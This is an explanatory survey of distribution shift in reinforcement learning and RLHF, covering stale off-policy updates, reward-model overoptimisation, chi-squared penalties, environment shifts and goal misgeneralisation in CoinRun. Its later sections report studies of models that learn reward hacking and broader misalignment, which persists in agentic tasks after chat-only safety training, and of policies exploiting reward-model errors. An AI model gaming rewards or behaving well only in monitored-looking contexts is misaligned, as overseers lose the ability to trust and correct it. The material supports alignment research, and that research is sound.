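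Moderate staleness has given mixed results. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that accuracy fell for every algorithm tested as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. *RLAX* (2025) found that a staleness limit of 32 did not slow learning per step compared with a limit of 16 when training a model with 32 billion parameters.

The type of correction can matter more than the age of the data. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics and gave the inference engine new parameters only every 64 or 96 updates. Each setting had three runs of 100 updates.

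| Updates between refreshes | No correction | Truncated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 74–78% | 76–81% |
| 96 | 10–28% | 76–79% |

PPO clipping was on in the uncorrected runs but never took effect. The training engine recomputed the old probabilities just before each update and made only one update per batch, so the ratio compared the model with itself and was always 1. Meanwhile, the KL divergence between the two engines' models reached 7 to 9 nats per token.

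Other mistakes had at first made truncated weighting look worse than a new method Pan was testing. In one setup, a queue meant to supply old data repeated its first batch for 33 updates, and the reward with truncated weights later fell to zero. When each update used a different batch, the reward reached 0.70. After the corrections, truncated weighting matched the new method in one training system but remained 7 to 10 points behind in the other.

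In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) made 1,024 updates for each round of generation instead of the usual four. Each update used a different part of the generated text, so the last part was 1,023 updates old when it was used. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates | GRPO, 1,024 updates | New method, 1,024 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
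| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |

The new method matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four of the five models, and training was about 1.5 times as fast on average. The reported scores are from each run's best checkpoint, selected on the same benchmarks, which raises every method's scores and can hide a decline late in training.

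Ordinary GRPO did badly with stale data because clipping removed the gradient from more and more tokens. Widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored fast learning at first, but accuracy later collapsed. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to responses with negative advantages in which some token's ratio had fallen below 0.0001. Removing only those tokens from the update did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after them did.

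This is the problem of uncorrected preceding text. If a response contains a token with a ratio of 0.0001, the current model would almost never reach the text after it. But GRPO still gives the later tokens nearly full weight if their own ratios are near 1. The new method keeps the wide clipping range and drops any negative-advantage response that contains such a low-ratio token.

Some fresh data still helped. Over a total of 4,096 updates to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 48.0% when the text was generated in four rounds and 45.7% when it was all generated at the start.

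## When the policy moves away from the reward model's training data

A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but not whether people would find a summary clear or a piece of advice helpful. For such tasks, developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the policy to score well on it. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually has three steps:

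1. Fine-tune a language model on examples of good responses. The result is the initial policy, π₀.
2. Sample pairs of responses from π₀, ask people which response in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to their choices.
3. Train the policy to produce responses with high scores, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from π₀.

Most reward models assume that people prefer response a to response b with probability

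1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

where r is the reward. A reward difference of 2 means that 88% of choices favour the better response. Training picks the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

As the policy changes, the reward model has to score responses unlike those in its training data. People still judge any given pair the same way, so this is covariate shift, where the input is the prompt and the two responses, and the output is the preference. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) adds that the reward model is generally misspecified. The best reward model for π₀'s responses is then not the best one for a later policy's, even with unlimited data.

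This shift is worse than ordinary covariate shift in one respect, because training moves the policy towards responses that score highly, and a response can score highly because the reward model overrates it.

### How choosing the highest score selects errors

Suppose the quality of π₀'s responses follows a standard normal distribution, and each score is the quality plus an independent standard normal error, which averages zero over random responses. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With ten responses, the highest score averages 2.18, but the quality of the chosen response averages only 1.09, and the other 1.09 is error. The same kind of selection inflated the action values in offline Q-learning.

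In this example, sampling more responses still improves quality, because quality makes up half of the winning score on average. Quality can fall if the errors are concentrated among unusual responses. Suppose instead that the scores are exact except for one response in 1,000, which is of a kind missing from the preference data and has a quality of −2 but a score of 5.

| Responses sampled | Chance of choosing the overrated kind | Average quality of the choice |
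|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.50 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.07 |

Testing the reward model on new pairs from π₀ would reveal almost nothing, because only about one pair in 500 contains an overrated response.

### The first systematic measurement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, in place of people, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, which they called overoptimisation.

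Let d be the square root of KL(π‖π₀). For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The fitted curves for the gold score R, measured from its starting level, were

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

with different values of α and β for each method. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, where n is about 150, and returns to its starting level at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

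Larger proxies had smaller β, so the gold score declined more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. More data helped beyond that point, but α and β did not follow a simple formula as the data grew. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

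Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. In their experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, although they warn that this could depend on the settings. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. Because the gold model defines what counts as good, the experiments leave out any difference between people's recorded choices and what they want.

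### What later measurements added

Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It treats β log(π/π₀) as the reward, where β now sets the strength of the implied KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still lists overoptimisation as a major problem.

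Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached with best-of-n sampling. This peak grew roughly like √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) fit the results with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M. Log M fit nearly as well, at 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

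Their explanation treats the policy as choosing among responses whose quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, using noisy comparisons. If the KL divergence is at most K, the average gain in quality is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the probability that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. Ten times as much data justifies a KL budget about 2.3 nats larger. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, but they did not train a policy or use human labels.

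### Why a small KL divergence can permit large errors

RLHF usually maximises the average score minus β times KL(π‖π₀). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose π₀ produces responses with an error above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy produces them with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like π₀. These responses add at least about 10 to the average score, and for large t the KL divergence is about

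(10/t) × (log(10t²) − 1).

For t = 1,000, the policy produces such responses 1% of the time and the KL divergence is 0.15. For t = 1,000,000, it produces them 0.001% of the time and the divergence is 0.0003. As t grows, the gain in score never falls below about 10, but the policy becomes almost identical to π₀, so the true quality of its responses does not improve unless quality is heavy-tailed too.

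This doesn't work if the errors are normal with standard deviation 1. Errors above 1,000 are then so rare that a policy producing them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors and quality are independent, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise the average quality without limit.

Two open reward models showed no clear sign of heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found one that scored 2.24, compared with a typical 0.33. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

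Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and in practice errors are probably not independent of quality. The theorem for heavy tails shows that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, but not that training will find them, and capping the score rules out such policies.

### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

Let w be the ratio π/π₀ for a response. Under the new policy, the KL divergence is the average of log w, and the chi-squared divergence is the average of w − 1. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 for t = 1,000 and 100 million for t = 1,000,000. A chi-squared penalty would therefore rule out the policies that a KL penalty allows.

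A limit on chi-squared also limits the second moment of w under π₀, which is 1 + χ². If e is the reward model's error on a response, the weighting identity and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

|E_π[e]| = |E_π₀[w e]| ≤ √((1 + χ²) × E_π₀[e²]).

If the root-mean-square error on π₀'s responses is 0.1 and χ² = 3, the average error on the new policy's responses is at most 0.2. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this bound for differences in reward, since comparisons reveal only differences. Very heavy tails can make the mean squared error infinite, in which case the bound doesn't limit the average error.

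Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, replaces log w in DPO with w + log w, which corresponds to a chi-squared penalty plus a KL penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(10), or 22,000. With the combined penalty, the limit is about 11.

One of their examples shows the trade-off. The initial policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, with probability 50%. It gives responses A and B with probability 5% each. One of these is worth 1 and the other 0, but neither appears in the preference data, so the reward model may rank them the wrong way round. All other responses are worth 0. The table shows the policies for β = 0.1.

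| | Initial policy | KL penalty | Chi-squared and KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rare response with the higher score | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| True average reward if the ranking is wrong | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| True average reward if the ranking is right | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

If the ranking is equally likely to be right or wrong, the two penalties do about equally well on average, but a wrong ranking does much less damage with the combined penalty.

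Huang and colleagues proved that, with a suitable β, the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well π₀ covers the policy that χPO's result is compared with, not on how well it covers every possible policy. This avoids the strong coverage requirement in much of offline reinforcement learning theory. But the best β depends on unknown quantities, and the error bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

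Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reached a similar penalty without assuming that the proxy reward comes from preference data. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r > 0 on the states and actions of the initial policy. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

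With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.5, the true gain is at least 0.375 if χ² = 4. If χ² = 9, the lower bound is negative, so the policy may not improve. Here χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, whereas RLHF usually compares only which actions they choose.

The distinction matters in long tasks. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changed the action probabilities but eventually took glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in action probabilities did not improve on the initial policy, whether the penalty used KL or chi-squared divergence. Penalising changes in the states and actions visited did improve on it, and chi-squared was only slightly better than KL.

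For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are the same. In an RLHF experiment with a gold model, the median true reward was 16.37 for the initial policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The difference between the last two medians was smaller than the variation across five runs with the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which would not be available in practice.

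### New labels and multiple reward models

A penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is fairly accurate. New labels on the current policy's responses can extend that region, as DAgger does in imitation learning. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that k rounds of labelling raise the final gold score by βd log k, if each round covers an equal part of the distance d and α and β stay the same. The new labels reduce the decline caused by responses outside the training distribution, but not the loss from random errors in the scores.

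*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small models and a gold model with 7 billion parameters. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

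Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, partly because it used more data. Restarting the policy from π₀ in each round also helped, because policies that had already overoptimised were hard to repair. A theoretical analysis, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), likewise finds that collecting comparisons of responses closer to the policy's own can reduce the error from the shift.

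Another remedy is to score each response with several reward models. If one model gives an odd response 5 and another gives it −1, using the lower score removes the incentive to produce it. This fails if all the models overrate the response. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. Averaging their scores was not significantly better than using the latest model alone. With larger reward models, averaging and taking the lowest score both worked substantially better, and by the fourth round their results came close to those from training on all the comparisons.

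The reward model can also be adapted without new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) repeatedly adjusted it to the current policy's responses during PPO, which sped up training and improved the true reward on a separate test.

### Reweighting the preference data

Ackermann and colleagues tried the classical correction. A pair of responses a and b from π₀ gets the weight

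(π(a)/π₀(a)) × (π(b)/π₀(b)),

where π is the current policy. People's preferences cancel from the ratio because they are the same under both policies. Both sets of probabilities are known, so there is no density ratio to estimate. However, each ratio is a product over every token in the response, so the weights can be extremely uneven. The researchers therefore raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of exp(100) into 1.1, and used relative ratios as well.

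After every 100,000 training samples, they retrained the reward model with these weights and changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of π₀. With two retrainings, the method beat ordinary PPO or GRPO in all six combinations of task and model. In a summarisation task with three runs, the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%.

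| Method | Share preferred to the reference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the changed KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Changed penalty, one weighted retraining | 68.6% |
| Changed penalty, two weighted retrainings | 71.7% |

Most of the gain came from the changed penalty. The weights added 1 to 4 points, which could be due to chance, since another run of ordinary PPO on the same task scored 64.4%. Powers between 0.001 and 0.03 gave results from 70.0% to 74.4%, with no clear trend. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

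Reweighting also can't add judgements that are missing from the preference data. If π₀ produces a kind of response once in a million tries, 100,000 comparisons will usually contain no examples of it.

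## When a trained policy meets a new environment

A policy can also fail after training because its environment changes. A robot might get a new camera, or a warehouse might move its shelves. The policy's parameters may stay the same, but its old behaviour no longer suits the situation.

### Five parts of the interaction that can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify shifts by splitting one step of interaction into factors:

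p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s, o) p(s′|s, a) p(r|s, a, s′),

where o is what the agent observes in state s. A shift is a change in at least one of the mechanisms behind these factors. The first factor refers only to the start of an episode, since later states follow from earlier ones. The change can come between training and use, during continued learning, or both.

Under this definition, ordinary learning does not cause a shift, because new parameters lead the agent to different states but leave the mechanisms unchanged. The difference between the states in an offline dataset and the states a learned policy visits is not a shift either. "Policy implementation" covers only changes in how given parameters produce actions, such as lower numerical precision or a mismatch between a language model's inference and training engines.

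A change resembles covariate shift if the best action for each input stays the same. The table applies this test to the five changes that Wibowo and colleagues made in a simulated grid.

| What changes | Change in the experiment | Closest classical case |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | The agent starts on the right instead of at the bottom | Covariate shift, if the agent sees the full state |
| Observations | The agent's view moves by one cell in each direction | Concept shift, because the same view now means a different state |
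| Policy implementation | The program rounds the scores that determine the action | Covariate shift, because different actions lead to different states |
| Transitions | Obstacles start to move | Concept shift |
| Rewards | Moving costs more, and the goal and obstacles matter less | Concept shift |

A change in observations can also be covariate shift. If a new camera produces images unlike any in training, but each image still identifies the state, the best action for every old image does not change.

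The grid had 30 × 30 cells, ten obstacles and one goal. Some agents used DQN, a form of Q-learning that reuses old data. Others used A2C or PPO, which learn from the current policy's data. Each agent trained for 250 episodes before one mechanism changed, then kept learning for another 150. The table shows success rates over the last 50 episodes, averaged over five runs.

| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
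|---|---|---|---|
| Just before any change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| Initial states | 48% | 81% | 62% |
| Observations | 61% | 65% | 90% |
| Policy implementation | 77% | 78% | 83% |
| Transitions | 91% | 44% | 40% |
| Rewards | 68% | 61% | 62% |

No method performed best after every change. DQN recovered well when the obstacles began to move, which was the most harmful change for the other two methods. Results varied widely between runs, so small differences mean little. Some of PPO's scores rose because it was still improving when the environment changed.

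DQN did worst under the change closest to covariate shift. This may be partly because the agent sees only the cells around it. If those cells are empty, the best move may be up for an agent that started at the bottom and left for one that started on the right. The best action for a given view can therefore change even though the best action for each position does not.

Policies that stop learning also respond differently to different kinds of shift, so a good result under one kind is weak evidence about another. Wibowo and colleagues cite results from the benchmark Robust-Gymnasium, where a PPO policy for the two-legged runner HalfCheetah scored 5,751 without noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the score to 901 when added to the observations and to 3,790 when added to the actions. On a simulated robot hand, a method called PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time after large colour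 changes but only 16% after large camera changes. Another method, SGQN, succeeded 32% of the time after the colour changes and 51% after the camera changes.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well agents generalise. In the original version, the character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward.

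Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that died or got stuck would instead show a failure of capability. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from exploiting errors in a reward model, because the agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained to maximise.

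To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is pursuing some goal, or that it is following an arbitrary rule linking observations to actions. They tested this on artificial paths through a grid. The goal explanation had a probability of 99.99% for a path to the place where the goal used to be, and 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random.

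The failure became less common as the coin's position varied more in training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it, and raising that share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the coin spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent then learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

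Small variations were not enough in a second game, where a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's training position within a region around the corner, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

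### Why weighting cannot separate the two goals

Suppose policy A seeks the coin and policy B runs to the end. If the coin is always at the end, both earn the same reward rᵢ in every training level i. For any weights wᵢ, both therefore have the same weighted total,

Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ,

so no choice of weights can favour A. Levels with the coin elsewhere lie outside the source's support, so there are no examples of them to weight. Which policy the agent learns then depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer goals that depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback.

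Now suppose that 2% of training levels have a randomly placed coin, and that B hits such a coin 40% of the time. If a coin is worth 10, A earns 10 per level on average and B earns 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 4 = 9.88, so the training objective now favors A. If every target level has a randomly placed coin, the density ratio is 50 for these training levels and 0 for the rest, and weighting by it widens the gap from 0.12 to 6. But the agents in the experiment learned to seek the coin without weights. This fits the classical result for correctly specified models, since A is the best policy in every level.

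Shah and colleagues' result is harder to explain with density ratios. Their training levels never had a coin in the left-hand 80%, so the source still did not cover the target. More varied training helped because it ruled out the policy of always running to the end. But an agent that sought the coin only in the last fifth of a level, and otherwise ran to the end, would still have done perfectly in training. Successful generalisation therefore depended on which of the remaining policies was easiest for the network to learn.

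Unlabelled target data can show that two goals now call for different behaviour, but not which goal the designer intended. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly when it kept learning, without rewards, on levels where the coin had been moved. The agent's preference for the coin therefore had to come from the original training or from the method's assumptions.

Sometimes even a person could not infer the intended goal from the training data. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which is a mistake only if the designer wanted it to pursue the shape rather than the colour.

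### Remedies in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought covariate shift into the AI safety literature. One of its five research problems was robustness to distributional change. For example, a cleaning robot trained in factories might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash a pet. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems to perform well in new conditions and to recognise when they were performing badly. They noted that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings were often very confident in their mistakes on noisy ones.

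They discussed importance weighting first, and warned that its variance can be very large or infinite. They also considered relying on a correctly specified model, perhaps a very flexible neural network. Both approaches assume covariate shift, which they called "untestable" and therefore likely to cause silent failures. They also proposed several other approaches:

- **Partial models** assume less about the data. For example, if a relation is linear and the noise averages zero at every input, least squares can recover the relation without knowing the rest of the noise distribution.
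- **Estimating the error rate from unlabelled data** requires assumptions about how the model's errors behave. It could still be useful when accurate prediction is impossible, because the system would only need to report that its error rate is high.
- **Training on several distributions** might produce a model that also works on a new one.
- **Responding to unfamiliar inputs** could mean asking a person, acting cautiously or gathering more information.

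Later results are mixed. Importance weighting worked in the census example but can lose its effect in large networks, and flexible models can still fail where training data are rare. In CoinRun, training on varied levels worked only when some levels placed the coin away from the end. The 100,000 original levels differed in many other ways, but those differences were not enough. Human corrections have helped physical robots.

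Detecting unfamiliar inputs is now a research field. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, where changes in brightness and contrast reveal the shift. Other shifts leave the distribution of observations unchanged. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time and has an accurate camera. Later it starts on the left 30% of the time, but the camera image is mirrored. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, so a monitor that only counts observations would detect nothing until the agent moved.

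### Safety training that works in one context

Safety training on language models can leave a similar ambiguity. If every training example is a conversation, a model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only in conversations fit the data equally well.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks (reward hacking) and had also become misaligned in other ways. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers then gave these models RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared on chat-like evaluations but persisted on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out work instead of just answering questions. Up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some of these agentic evaluations.

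Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When they told it in a system prompt to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the coding data, the rate was 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% without the prompt and 31.2% with it.

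Safety training after the harmful data worked better in these experiments. When GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned with the coding prompt, and close to zero without it. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they only approximate the reinforcement learning in Anthropic's study.

Two other papers examined the earlier step, from reward hacking to wider misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. Most of their models learned to exploit the tasks, but wider misalignment appeared inconsistently. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment rose when reward hacking began and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. These results bear only indirectly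 on whether safety training carries over from chats to agentic tasks.

### Distributional shift or the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues classify goal misgeneralisation as a failure under distributional shift because it appears when the environment changes. They compare it with supervised models that rely on features which predict the label only in the training data. Methods that look for relations which hold across many environments might therefore help with both problems. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that methods for particular shifts can help with corresponding safety problems, and that some shifts and safety problems can be formally reduced to each other.

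The other description is that the agent had already learned something wrong in training, and moving the coin only exposed the mistake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses CoinRun as an example of a model producing the right outputs for the wrong reasons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise separates robustness from having an appropriate objective, since a system can pursue the intended task and still fail in new conditions.

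Both descriptions fit CoinRun. If the screen shows the coin, the best move for each screen is the same in training and testing, so the change is covariate shift with missing support. But that classification does not distinguish an agent that gets stuck from one that runs skilfully past the coin. Langosco and colleagues argue that the second failure can be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also points out that a greater distance between distributions does not generally mean a greater risk of catastrophe.

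However, it can be hard to tell which goal an agent has learned. PPO trains a policy and a value function together, and in CoinRun the two did not match. The value function gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the policy took the agent straight through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached it.

A single wrong goal describes a model even less well when the model behaves well in chats and badly in coding contexts. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that such models learn behaviours tied to particular contexts. The amount of harm then depends on how often those contexts occur, as under covariate shift. At the rates for the GPT-4o mixture, about 2% of answers would be misaligned if a tenth of requests resembled the coding prompt, and about 11% if half did. A developer could calculate this by reweighting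 test results, but only after finding out which contexts to test.
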